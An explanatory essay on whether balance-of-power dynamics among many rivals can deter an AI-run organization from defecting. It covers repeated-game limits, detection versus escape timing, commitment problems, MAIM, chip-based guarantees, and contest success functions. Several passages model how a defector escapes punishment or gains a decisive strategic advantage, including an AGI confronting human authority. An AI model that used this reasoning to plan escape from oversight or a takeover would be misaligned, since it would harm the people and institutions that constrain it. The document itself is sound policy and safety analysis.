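# Can many rival powers limit what one AI-run organization gains by defecting?

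## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

The balance-of-power argument about advanced AI holds that a powerful organization has little to gain from breaking its commitments as long as many others of similar strength are watching it. The others would discover the breach, resist it and punish the offender. The argument draws on the study of international relations, where alliances form against a state that threatens to dominate the rest, and on economics, where competition limits what a single firm can take from its customers. Since about 2015, people who build or study AI have applied it to AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

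For example, suppose a company sells cloud computing and has handed most of its operating decisions to AI systems, which set prices, order chips and run network security. Its contracts bar it from entering its competitors' networks. Then an AI system finds a flaw in software that every competitor uses, and the company could use it to take over their machines in a weekend. Or suppose a treaty caps the computing power anyone may use to train one AI model, and the company could quietly exceed the cap and have a far stronger model than anyone else for a year.

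Quite a few parties might notice a defection. The competitors' security staff could see odd traffic, the grid operator sees the power draw, the chip supplier knows how many chips it shipped, and employees talk. Several of these parties can also respond by disconnecting their systems, stopping deliveries, suing or asking a government for sanctions. In the extreme, a government could attack the defector's data centre.

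Such a company is an *AI-run organization*, meaning a firm, agency or armed force in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions. Seizing the machines or passing the cap would be a *defection*, which means breaking a commitment, rule or law that others relied on, in order to gain by it. *Capability parity* means that no organization is much stronger than its rivals in the abilities that decide a conflict. *Vigilance* is how likely others are to notice a defection and identify who did it, and how quickly they would do so.

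### Why reputation may stop being enough

Most organizations keep most of their promises without anyone forcing them, because they want to go on doing business. Suppose the cloud company earns 50 million dollars a year from customers who would leave if they learned of a break-in. A break-in that gains it 30 million is then a bad trade, but one that gains it 5 billion may be worthwhile, since that equals a hundred years of income from those customers. Reputation restrains an organization only while its future dealings are worth more to it than one defection. Game theorists write this comparison as a formula for repeated games.

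Greater capability changes both sides of that comparison. A more capable organization can gain more from a single defection. Future dealings are also worth less to it, because if its AI systems can design its chips, write its software and guard its sites, it has less need of suppliers and customers who trust it. The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The holder has no need to protect its reputation, because nobody could refuse to deal with it.

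Rivals come in on the side of the prize. If they can keep it small, the ordinary wish to go on doing business may be enough again, even for a very capable organization. The argument for thinking that they can has three steps:

1. Others detect the defection, early enough to act and with enough certainty about who did it.

2. Others resist it. They are strong enough to hold on to most of what the defector is trying to take.

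3. Others punish it. They take back part of the gain, or impose costs that outweigh it.

Conclusion: the largest gain that an organization can reach through a single defection is small.

The steps depend on one another, because rivals must both notice a theft and be strong enough to respond to it. They must also be willing to punish the defector. Punishment is a burden on whoever carries it out, so a competitor that the defector has left alone may prefer to leave it to others. The usual answer is that this competitor would be the next target, but that will motivate it only if it foresees the danger.

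### Statesmen and shopkeepers

The Scottish philosopher David Hume published the classic short treatment, *Of the Balance of Power*, in 1752. He asked whether the idea was modern or only the phrase, and he found the idea throughout Greek history. The Athenians backed Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won the battle of Leuctra, then immediately switched to Sparta's side. In Greece, he wrote, "every prevailing power was sure to meet with a confederacy against it", often a confederacy of its former friends. He thought it mattered little whether the states acted from envy or prudence, since the effect was the same.

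Hume also explained why Greece suited balancing so well. Each republic was small compared with the whole, and sieges were difficult. In present terms, the republics had roughly equal capabilities and attacking was hard. Rome, his largest case, counts against his argument, because its neighbours never combined against it and it subdued them one after another. Hume's evidence is a set of well-chosen episodes, not a count of how often balancing succeeds.

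Hume's account is hard to apply to defection. He says the leading state in Greece made enemies because of its strength, "however moderate in the exercise of its authority". But if rivals combine against a strong power no matter how it behaves, that power gains little by keeping its word. The argument about defection depends on rivals turning on a leader that breaks its word and leaving an honest one alone.

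The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that when states have no government above them and each wants to survive, balances of power tend to form, whether or not any statesman intends them to. The mechanism is attractive when applied to AI-run organizations because it does not require goodwill from the AI systems in charge.

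The other model is competition among firms. A shop that sells short weight loses its customers to the shop next door, without anyone forming an alliance or declaring war. Customers punish the shop just by buying where it suits them, so punishment in a market requires much less of those who punish than it does among states. It works only while the shop next door has goods to sell and customers can tell that the weight is short. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on redistributing power in the age of AI, compares one of its proposed checks to the way market competition limits the power of companies. It appeals to the New Deal-era view of American antitrust law as a way to discipline concentrated private power, not merely to make markets efficient. On that view, a government has to protect competition by law because a winning firm will try to end it.

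### "Many, many AIs"

The argument entered public debate about AI in December 2015, when OpenAI was founded as a non-profit laboratory with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. The two explained their thinking in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, which the blogger Scott Alexander quoted at length in his essay *Should AI Be Open?*. Musk described a choice between many AIs and a small number of them, and said, "We think probably many is good." Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, rather than in the hands of "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". OpenAI would therefore share whatever it developed.

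Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman's answer is an early statement of the argument. He said humans protect themselves against Dr. Evil because most humans are good and can collectively contain the rest, and he thought it likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He feared a single AI a billion times stronger than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong.

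Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, reproduces an account of a dinner at which OpenAI's founders compared a few AI systems controlled by big corporations with many independent ones. They preferred many, which would provide "checks and balances on each other". In the same account, Musk tells Levy that the best defence against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

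Altman compared a world of many roughly equal AIs with one in which a single AI is a billion times more powerful than the rest. Almost anyone would choose the first, but he did not say what happens in intermediate cases, such as when one organization is twice as strong as the next or a year ahead of it. He also assumed, by analogy with people, that most AIs would side with the defenders, though in 2015 there was no evidence for or against this.

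Musk was still making the same argument in 2023, when he was starting his own AI company, xAI. Fortune (2023) quoted him that July as saying, "You don't want to have a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI." His remedy in 2015 had been to give the technology away, but now it was to build another competitor. These remedies affect parity quite differently, since a published model can in principle raise everyone to the same level, while a new company adds one more strong player and leaves the weak ones where they were.

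By 2019 researchers had worked out a fuller version of the argument. The most careful summary comes from an opponent, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he paraphrased what he had heard several times. According to this argument, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is very unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. AI should therefore develop as the Industrial Revolution did, with continuous growth spread over many projects that acquire one another's advances through trade and theft. Other projects will then always be only slightly less powerful than the leader, and "coalitions will act to counterbalance the technological advantage of the frontrunner".

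Unlike Altman's version, this one gives a reason to expect parity even if nobody gives anything away. Technology spreads through sales, imitation and spying, and this *diffusion* evens out the differences between rivals. People who held the view often cited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo accepted that forecast for the sake of argument and still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage above 30 per cent, because at such speeds even a project only slightly ahead in time would be far ahead in technology.

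### The defenders of 2025 and 2026

The most prominent recent defence of the argument, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), concerns states. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They describe a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. When a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The result would be a world in which "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". By strategic monopoly they mean an advantage that upsets even the nuclear balance and leaves rivals' fate up to one state, which is close to a decisive strategic advantage. They hold that MAIM already describes the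 position of the AI superpowers.

All three steps appear in their proposal, but in a different order. Rivals watch one another's projects, and the measures for keeping the regime stable include transparency into data centres and clearly communicated ladders of escalation. Yet rivals strike before the dominant AI exists, when the state building it may have broken no promise. They are responding to its strength, as Hume's Greeks did. As historical examples, the proposal cites Bertrand Russell's call for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These examples support the proposal less than they appear to, because nobody carried out either plan and both countries got their arsenals.

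Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with the OpenAI founders about who should be part of the balance. They want several superpowers to hold each other in check and want capable AI kept away from terrorists and small pariah states. They warn that "unsecured or open-weight AI" adds to the danger (an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download). In 2015, Musk and Altman thought the balance depended on wide access. Which view is right depends on what a weak actor can do with a strong model. Each new holder strengthens the balance if it can mostly help to watch and defend, but becomes another party to deter if it can build a pathogen.

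Other writers doubt that parity will come about by itself and want to create it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices in AI chips that could verify compliance with rules about how the chips are used and, if the parties wish, enforce those rules. It discusses using them for "balance of power guarantees", aimed at "preventing one state from getting too far ahead of others in overall AI capabilities". States could cap the scores that their models may reach on capability tests, although the paper calls this technically quite difficult because the tests would have to work even when a developer tries to cheat. A simpler design is a mutual veto, in which each bloc can switch off much of the others' AI computing power through an operating licence, giving it a quick and easy way to resist or punish a defector. The paper concedes that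 even fully equal AI capabilities would not rule out destabilizing shifts in power from other causes.

*The Digital Gorilla* accepts competition as a check but does not consider it sufficient alone. It argues that distributed systems cope badly with shocks that hit everyone at once, and that spreading power too widely can set off a race to the bottom in standards. It proposes adding duties of loyalty and care for those who deploy AI, and independent oversight bodies with subpoena power. That power would help with detection, one of the three steps, and rivals do not have it.

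### Unprofitable, or only survivable?

People who appeal to a balance of power often treat two claims as one. The first is that rivals make defection *unprofitable*, so the defector ends up no better off than if it had kept its word. The second is that rivals make defection *survivable*, so everyone else stays alive and in charge of their own affairs.

Whether defection pays and whether everyone else survives it are separate questions. A company that copies a competitor's model and pays a fine smaller than its takings makes a profit, and everyone else survives. A company that releases an engineered virus to cripple a competitor, then collapses under the retaliation, gains nothing, but millions of people may die.

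Altman's reply about Dr. Evil concerns survival, because he expected bad actors to try and the others to contain them. MAIM rests on unprofitability, because its purpose is to deter any state from trying. It also suggests some pessimism about survival, since rivals strike early because they may not be able to later.

The difference matters because the prospect of an unprofitable defection restrains an organization only if it weighs its gains, and does so correctly. An AI-run organization might misjudge its rivals' strength, or its AI systems might have a goal that punishment would not deter them from pursuing. In either case, the argument rests only on the claim about survival, to which Alexander objected that sharing AI designs lets the most careless developer set the pace.

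Having more rivals makes this harder. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models one AGI, meaning an AI about as capable as a human across most tasks, that decides whether to confront a single human authority. The arrangement is safe when the AGI's incentive to confront is negative. The paper says that with several AGIs, humans might play them off against each other in a "balance of power" strategy, but that such interactions "are difficult to formalize" and a single AGI without a negative incentive could destabilize the whole system. It offers this as a comment on possible extensions and does not prove it. Each added rival could punish a defector, but could also defect. If each of twenty organizations has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of attempting a catastrophic defection, the chance that at least one tries is about 18 per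 cent a year. The others would have to survive a year with at least one attempt about once every five or six years, even if defection looked unprofitable to nearly all of them nearly all of the time.

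## How do rivals limit the gain from one defection?

*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) describes agreements that no court enforces. Each party decides for itself whether to continue, and it stops if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. A treaty between great powers is an agreement of this kind, and so is a contract with a company too strong to sue.

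### When honesty pays

Suppose an organization earns π each year by dealing honestly. It values a dollar next year at a fraction δ of a dollar today, called the discount factor. Defecting brings an immediate gain of G on top of that year's income. With probability p, others discover the defection and stop dealing with the organization for good, so it loses its honest income from the next year on.

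The lost income has a present value of δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1−δ). The organization loses it only if others find out, so the expected loss is p times that sum. Defection therefore does not pay as long as

G ≤ pδπ/(1−δ).

With π = 1 and δ = 0.95, all future honest income is worth 19. The limit on G is 17.1 if p is 0.9, and 2.85 if p is 0.15. These numbers and those in the worked examples below are illustrative.

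The cloud company with an honest income of 50 million dollars a year would be tempted only by a prize above 855 million under the better watch, or above about 140 million under the worse one. Under either watch, it would pass up a break-in worth 30 million but be tempted by one worth 5 billion. The quality of the watch matters only for prizes between the two thresholds.

A defector that is not caught can defect again, but this does not change the limit. An organization that defects in every period until someone catches it has an expected income of (π+G)/(1−δ(1−p)), which exceeds an honest organization's total of π/(1−δ) exactly when G is above the limit already given. When G is above that limit, repetition raises the reward. With G = 5 and p = 0.15, a habitual defector can expect about 31, against 20 for an honest organization.

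Results in game theory known as folk theorems show, roughly, that players who deal with one another repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it, provided they are patient enough and can observe one another well enough. Honest dealing is one such outcome, but there are many others, including some in which everyone cheats, so the theorems show that rivals could keep one another honest but not that they will.

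Rivals can limit the gain from defecting only if their threats to punish a defector are credible. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) modelled the unwritten promises between a firm and an employee as perfect equilibria of a repeated game, which rule out threats that nobody would want to carry out when the time came. If a rival would rather leave the punishing to others, its threat is not credible. MacLeod and Malcomson add that each side needs to know that the other is behaving as the arrangement requires.

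### What more rivals do to the limit

Rivals help most obviously by raising p. If one watcher has a 15 per cent chance of noticing a defection, fourteen such watchers acting independently have a 90 per cent chance that at least one of them notices. On the numbers above, that raises the limit on G from 2.85 to about 17. This holds only if the watchers are independent, and fourteen companies that rent the same monitoring software are closer to one watcher than to fourteen.

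Rivals can also shorten the time in which gains accumulate. The inequality assumes that discovery comes within one period. Suppose instead that the defector collects a gain of g in each of L periods before anyone has a chance to find out. It then collects more, and the punishment is further off. The limit on the gain per period becomes

g ≤ pπδ^L/(1−δ^L).

At p = 0.9, the break-even gain from defecting is 17.1 a year if discovery comes after one year, 8.3 after two, 3.1 after five and 1.3 after ten. A defection that brings in 1.5 a year therefore loses far more than it gains if others will probably notice within a year, but it pays if it can run for ten years.

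Taking back the gains also helps, but mainly where detection is already good. If a caught defector must return half of what it took, the limit rises from 17.1 to about 31 at p = 0.9, but only from 2.85 to 3.1 at p = 0.15, because there the defector usually escapes detection and keeps everything.

Honest income probably falls as rivals multiply, because they compete for the same customers, but the reasoning so far assumes that it stays the same. With lower profits, the organization has less to lose by cheating. If competition cuts the cloud company's yearly profit from 50 million dollars to 10 million, its limit at p = 0.9 drops from 855 million to 171 million. On these numbers, raising p from 0.15 to 0.9 multiplies the limit by six, so cutting profit to a sixth cancels the increase. Competition can therefore weaken the restraint that watchful rivals provide, unless they can also impose penalties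 that do not depend on profit, such as seizing data centres.

The organization's partners could instead pay it more for honesty. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) analyses a series of agreements between a principal who can commit to the current agreement and an agent who can renege on it. Every efficient series eventually reaches a stage that gives the agent the most it could get from any efficient, self-enforcing series. Because the best terms come later, the agent has something to lose by reneging early. But this becomes expensive if the organization's abilities are growing. If the most it could take by defecting doubles, its honest income has to double too, and its partners would be paying it more merely because it had become more dangerous. If defecting would give it a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could pay it enough to match that.

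### False alarms

Rivals sometimes punish an organization that has done nothing wrong. Let f be the chance per period that this happens to an honest organization, and let p now be the chance of punishment in a period when it defects. The limit becomes

G ≤ δ(p−f)π/(1−δ(1−f)).

False alarms lower the limit in two ways. They shrink p−f, the extra risk an organization runs by defecting. They also make an honest future less valuable, since the organization may lose it anyway. At p = 0.9, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent cuts the limit from 17.1 to 8.3. The limit is zero if rivals punish honest organizations as often as defectors.

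False alarms weaken the case for many watchers when a single alarm is enough to bring punishment. If each of the fourteen watchers has a 1 per cent chance per period of raising a false alarm, an honest organization faces a 13 per cent chance of punishment every period, and the limit on G is only 4.2. A single watcher with the same error rate gives a limit of 2.2, so adding thirteen more less than doubles it. If at least two watchers must raise the alarm before anyone acts, the chance of catching a defector falls to 64 per cent, but false alarms almost disappear and the limit rises to 10.4. Rivals that compare evidence before they retaliate can therefore deter more than rivals that each act on their own suspicions.

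### A small chance of getting away for good

So far a defector that others catch always pays. The most important effect of rivals may be on the cases in which it does not. Let q be the chance that the defector escapes punishment altogether and keeps a lasting prize worth V, such as control over every competitor's machines. As a first approximation, defection does not pay as long as

(ordinary gain) + qV ≤ (expected loss).

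This is an approximation because a defector that escapes also avoids the loss, but the error is small when q is small. If the ordinary gain is 2, the expected loss is 17.1 and the prize is 10,000 (five hundred times the value of all the organization's honest income), q must be below about 0.0015, or roughly one in 660. With the worse monitoring, where the expected loss is 2.85, q must be below about one in 12,000.

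Heavier punishment barely changes this. An organization whose honest future is worth 19 can lose at most 19 plus whatever it already owns, but the prize has no similar limit. Leaving existing property aside, even certain detection raises the highest tolerable q only from 0.0015 to 0.0017. When the prize is this large, rivals deter defection mainly by making escape nearly impossible or by shrinking the prize.

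This value for the prize may be too high. Many people, and the boards of most companies, would refuse a gamble with one chance in 500 of owning the world if losing meant ruin. An organization that mainly wants to stay in business might put V at 50, and rivals could then tolerate a 30 per cent chance of escape. The chance they can tolerate therefore depends heavily on how an AI-run organization values very large prizes. If its AI systems value a thousand times the resources a thousand times as much, the strict limit applies.

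A defector is restrained by its own estimate of q, which can be badly wrong. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked immediately, so the two sides' estimates of victory added up to more than one. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not just announce these advantages, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Russia resisted a compromise partly because it believed Japan would not dare to attack.

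Rivals in the AI field would have a similar problem, because a company that has quietly fixed the flaw in its network deters nobody until others learn of the fix. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives several reasons to expect worse misjudgements with AI than with armies. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a chance of victory, the weapons would be new, and there would be no similar conflicts to learn from. Each side also has a reason to bluff. Goldstein is writing about a conflict between AI systems and humanity, but these difficulties arise equally when one AI-run organization judges the strength of another. Under the numbers above, an organization that put its chance of escape at 1 per cent when it was really 0.1 per cent would defect and probably be ruined.

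### Detection, response and escape

Whether a defector gets away depends largely on a race between two clocks. The escape time is how long it needs to become too strong to be punished. Against this the rivals have to set their detection lag, the time until someone able to respond discovers the defection, and then the time that the response itself takes. For punishment to restrain the defector,

detection lag + response time < escape time.

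Suppose rivals need 30 days to discover that a company has broken a cap on computing power, and another 60 to agree on a response and cut off its chips and electricity. If the company needs 120 days to reach the point where they can no longer stop it, they cut it off with 30 days to spare. If it needs only 60, they are still preparing their response when it reaches that point, even though they discovered the breach 30 days earlier.

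In the second case, the threat of punishment does not deter the defector, however severe the punishment, because the defector knows when it decides that nobody will be able to carry it out. The repeated-game inequality fails for the same reason. It assumes future periods in which others can still refuse to trade with the defector or cut off its supplies, and there are no such periods once the defector is beyond their reach.

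Meeting the timing condition on average is not enough either. Suppose detection takes 30 days on average, and a breach that is still undetected has the same chance of being discovered each day. The response still takes 60 days and escape 120, so rivals must discover the breach within 60 days. They fail about 13.5 per cent of the time. If the defector always succeeds in those cases, q is 0.135, about 90 times the limit of 0.0015 found above. To bring q down to that limit, escape would have to take about 255 days, or about 125 days if rivals watched more closely and cut the average detection time to 10 days.

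Rivals can also respond faster by preparing in advance. A supplier that already has the contractual right to suspend deliveries can do so without two months of negotiation. Automatic penalties are faster still, but they take effect just as quickly after a false alarm, and they often leave no time to check the evidence.

### Promises that a rising power cannot make

The timing condition concerns an organization that has already broken its word. A harder problem is an organization that has kept its word but could soon break it without fear of punishment. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but both know that at least one of them will later have reason to break the deal.

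Fearon illustrates the difficulty with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Repeated dealings cannot keep the peace, however much the two care about the future, because a betrayed gunslinger may be too badly hurt or dead to retaliate. An effective sheriff could enforce the bargain. In a town with many gunslingers, the others might enforce it instead, and this is the strongest reason for wanting many rivals rather than two. But they cannot enforce it if the first to shoot can kill all the others, and an attack on software that all the rivals use might have a similar effect.

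Fearon then considers two states whose relative strength is changing. The rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and it cannot commit now to asking for less. The most it can offer the declining state is everything in dispute today, followed by a poor bargain from then on. If the expected decline is large compared with the cost of war, the declining state does better to attack now. The peace it would have to accept later is reason enough to attack, even if it does not fear an invasion. The two states can therefore end up fighting even when they agree completely about their relative strength and each other's aims.

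Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans. But the promise would have been pointless, because once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. He thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

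Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that several such models share one condition for bargaining to break down. In these models, each side can use force to lock in some share of what is in dispute, but fighting destroys part of the total. The bargaining surplus is what remains after each side receives as much as it could get by force. Bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than this surplus. In a simple case with very patient states, suppose war would destroy a fifth of the total. The declining state then prefers to fight if its rival's chance of victory is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no jump is large enough to make it prefer fighting.

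The speed of a rise in power matters as much as its size. In that example, a rise of 40 points in one step would cause a war, whereas four steps of 10 points, with time to renegotiate after each, would not meet Powell's condition. A period lasts as long as the parties need to strike a new bargain. Governments may need months, and an AI developer can release a new model or two in that time, so a rise that looks gradual to its engineers could happen within a single period.

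Goldstein applies this reasoning to AI and expects such jumps. More data and computing power make models more capable in a fairly regular way, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI systems that improve AI systems could speed up progress. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* considers the extreme case, in which a state gains a decisive strategic advantage and could then ignore every treaty it had signed. The essay estimates a chance above 50 per cent that a state would gain such an advantage by developing superintelligence alone, but gives no calculation.

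Goldstein's account of power shifts applies to AI-run organizations better than the rest of his argument, because it needs only two parties and a fast change in their relative strength. His argument that AI systems and humans would find it hard to keep a war limited applies less well. He bases it on their lack of matching cities, civilians and territory to spare, but two AI-run companies do have matching assets, such as data centres, customers and suppliers. They could respond in kind without destroying each other. His analysis also covers only AI systems of roughly human-level power, since he thinks bargaining models are uninteresting when one side is vastly stronger.

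### Can rivals spare an honest leader?

Early strikes like those MAIM proposes lower q, but they also lower the value of staying honest, because an attack on an honest leader has the same effect in the inequality as a false alarm. A leader that expects sabotage whatever it does has little to lose by racing to the point where sabotage no longer works.

How well rivals can limit the gain from a defection depends on what they can see. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make, not from economic growth beyond anyone's control. If the investment is perfectly transparent, their model predicts peace, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* uses nuclear weapons to explain why. Building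 them can take many years, so stronger states that know about the programme could strike before it produces any weapons, and a state that expects this has no reason to start. In the timing condition, this is a case where the detection lag is close to zero and the escape time is years.

The result changes when investments are hidden, because a state may hope to finish one before its rivals can stop it, and rivals who know this may strike without conclusive evidence. Investment in advanced AI seems to be partly visible and partly hidden. According to the essay on competition over advanced AI, outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but will find it far harder to tell which algorithms run inside, especially once developers keep their best models to themselves. A rival would probably notice a defector building a new site but might well miss a better training method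 that doubled the value of the old one.

These models may exaggerate the danger. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that keep revising uncertain estimates of the balance of power, and concludes that earlier models predict too many wars and overstate the threat from a sudden window of opportunity. Tests on power shifts and wars between states support the model, though commitment problems can still cause war in it. Rivals that are unsure whether a leader is pulling away have less reason to attack, which helps an honest leader but also gives a secret defector more time.

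A leader can also try to remove the reason for an attack. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength. In the classical European balance of power, states that won territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. AI makes such a transfer easier in one respect, because a developer can hand over a copy of its model and keep the original. Goldstein would instead limit how fast AI capabilities grow and stop AI systems from improving AI systems. But he warns that some bargains themselves shift power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker and may be unable to resist the next demand. Mutual vetoes over computing power partly avoid this problem if both sides depend on their chips to a similar degree, because each then gives up something similar at the same time.

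The essay on competition over advanced AI suggests another kind of commitment: the AI system itself would refuse to help its owner overpower other countries. Unlike a threat of sanctions, this restraint could in principle last after rivals lose the ability to punish the owner. Before relying on it, rivals would have to verify that the system would really refuse and that the owner runs no other system that lacks this restraint. They would also need some assurance that the owner could not retrain the system later, when nobody was strong enough to object.

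## How evenly matched must the rivals be?

The calculations above used an illustrative value for q, the defector's chance of getting away for good. Once rivals have discovered a defection and started to resist it, q depends mainly on how strong the defector is compared with the organizations that resist. Economists who study conflict model this with a contest success function, which uses the force on each side to calculate each side's chance of winning everything in dispute. The result can also represent the share of the disputed goods that each side ends up with.

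### Turning force into winnings

In the version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, call the workhorse of the field, a side with force F₁ facing a side with force F₂ wins

F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m).

The exponent m is *decisiveness*, meaning how strongly an advantage in force turns into an advantage in outcome. The stronger side's winnings are as follows.

| Decisiveness (m) | 10 per cent stronger | Twice as strong | Five times as strong |
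|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 69% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 96% |
| 4 | 59% | 94% | 99.8% |

Whether two organizations are "roughly equal" therefore depends on m as well as on their strength. A two-to-one advantage gives the stronger one a modest edge when m is 0.5 and makes its victory close to certain when m is 4.

One way to derive the formula is to suppose that each side's performance on the day is its force multiplied by a random factor, and that the better performance wins. If the random factor follows an exponential distribution, this gives the formula with m = 1. Other distributions give other values of m. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that a higher m goes with less noise, which means luck matters less to the outcome.

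Repeated engagements are a reason to expect high decisiveness (m) between AI-run organizations. At m = 1, a side that is twice as strong as its rival wins a single engagement 67 per cent of the time. If the two sides fight nine independent engagements and whoever wins most of them takes everything, the stronger side wins 86 per cent of the time, as if m were about 2.6. AI systems could fight thousands of small engagements over a network in a day, so luck would mostly even out. But if each side keeps only what it wins in each engagement, the stronger side still ends up with about 67 per cent, however many engagements there are. A fight over one master key is therefore more decisive than a fight over a million separate customer accounts.

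The formula also assumes that only the ratio of forces matters. An alternative, the logistic version, uses the difference:

1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂−F₁))).

Here k sets how much each unit of difference in force counts. With k = 1, a side with force 2 beats a side with force 1 about 73 per cent of the time. If both become ten times stronger, the stronger side wins 99.995 per cent of the time. The ratio version with m = 1 gives 67 per cent in both cases. So if everyone improves and the rivals stay at half the leader's strength, their chances hold steady in the ratio version but fall towards zero in the logistic one. Economists use the ratio version more, partly because in several standard models the logistic one has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning no stable pair of choices for the two sides. This makes the ratio version mathematically convenient, but real conflicts may not follow it.

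Defenders often have an advantage beyond the size of their force. Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent this with a weight φ on the defender's side and 1−φ on the attacker's. With φ = 0.8, a defender wins 80 per cent of the time against an attacker of equal force. For an even chance, the attacker needs four times the defender's force when decisiveness, m, is 1, but only twice the force when m is 2, so higher decisiveness reduces the defender's advantage. Where attacking is easier than defending, φ is below one half.

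Some versions also allow a stalemate. In one, when the sides have forces of 2 and 1, the stronger side has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the weaker side has a 25 per cent chance, and the remaining 25 per cent is the chance of a stalemate. A stalemate deters a defector nearly as well as a victory for its rivals, since the defector has used up resources fighting and gained nothing.

### When winning pays for the next fight

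The contests so far have been isolated events. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Jack Hirshleifer, the economist who coined the term "technologies of conflict" for these functions, asks what happens when contests continue. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each participant divides its effort between producing with the resources it has and fighting to acquire or defend resources. He argues that anarchy can settle into an order of its own, but that this order is fragile and may collapse into a formless state he calls amorphy or turn into a hierarchy.

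He finds that anarchy lasts only under two conditions. Decisiveness must be low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and each participant's income must exceed the minimum it needs to stay viable.

A simple case shows why decisiveness matters so much. Suppose two organizations fight in rounds, divide the disputed resources according to the formula, and put all their winnings into the next round. If one starts a round x times as strong as the other, it ends the round x^m times as strong. With m = 2, a lead of 10 per cent grows to 21 per cent, then 46 per cent, and after five rounds the leader is 21 times as strong. With m = 0.5, an organization that starts four times as strong is only twice as strong after one round and 1.2 times as strong after three. In this simple case, the dividing line is exactly m = 1, where the ratio doesn't change.

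When decisiveness is high, even a weak organization may have a reason to start fights. If it waits, the strongest will absorb the others and become harder to beat, so its best chance may be to attack a much richer rival early.

Hirshleifer (2000) concludes in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* that "success feeds on success" in the long run, so one participant probably ends up dominating unless decisiveness is relatively low. He applies the analysis to war, strikes and lockouts, lawsuits, crime and redistributive politics. Decisiveness can differ a great deal among these kinds of conflict. For the same two companies, it might be low in court and high in a cyberattack. A defector that can choose the kind of contest would choose one that suits its strength, so the strongest organization would choose the most decisive contest available.

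These results assume that each side acts as a single decision-maker. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts the breaking point of Hirshleifer's model at a decisiveness somewhere above one. He instead models groups whose members face a collective action problem, since each would rather leave the effort to the others. In his version, the balance of fighting and production survives even with high decisiveness and strict income requirements, although it gradually becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises.

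Hausken's correction is reassuring about rivalries between human institutions, which have strikes, shirking and internal quarrels, but it may be less reassuring about AI-run organizations. An organization run by thousands of copies of one AI system might have much less internal friction, which would make it closer to Hirshleifer's single decision-maker than any army or company has been. Whether copies actually cooperate this well has to be tested, and the answer could differ between systems.

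The income condition limits how many rivals there can be. If an industry earns 1 billion dollars a year above its running costs and each company has to spend 120 million a year on new models to stay in business, the industry can support at most eight companies. If the necessary spending rises to 300 million, it can support only three. The survivors will probably buy the chips and hire the staff of the companies that drop out, so the field becomes smaller and more concentrated without anyone defecting.

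### Counting only those who join

The rivals' strength matters only if they use it. Suppose a defector has strength 3 and faces five rivals of strength 1 each. It is by far the strongest organization, but it has only three eighths of the total force. If some rivals combine their forces and the rest stand aside, the defector's chance of winning is as follows.

| Rivals that join | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
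|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 26% | 11% |
| 4 | 43% | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% | 99% |

At m = 2, the defector loses about three times in four if all five rivals join against it, but wins more than two times in three if only two do. Everyone's capabilities are the same in both cases, so a measure of parity based only on capabilities cannot by itself show whether the defector is in danger.

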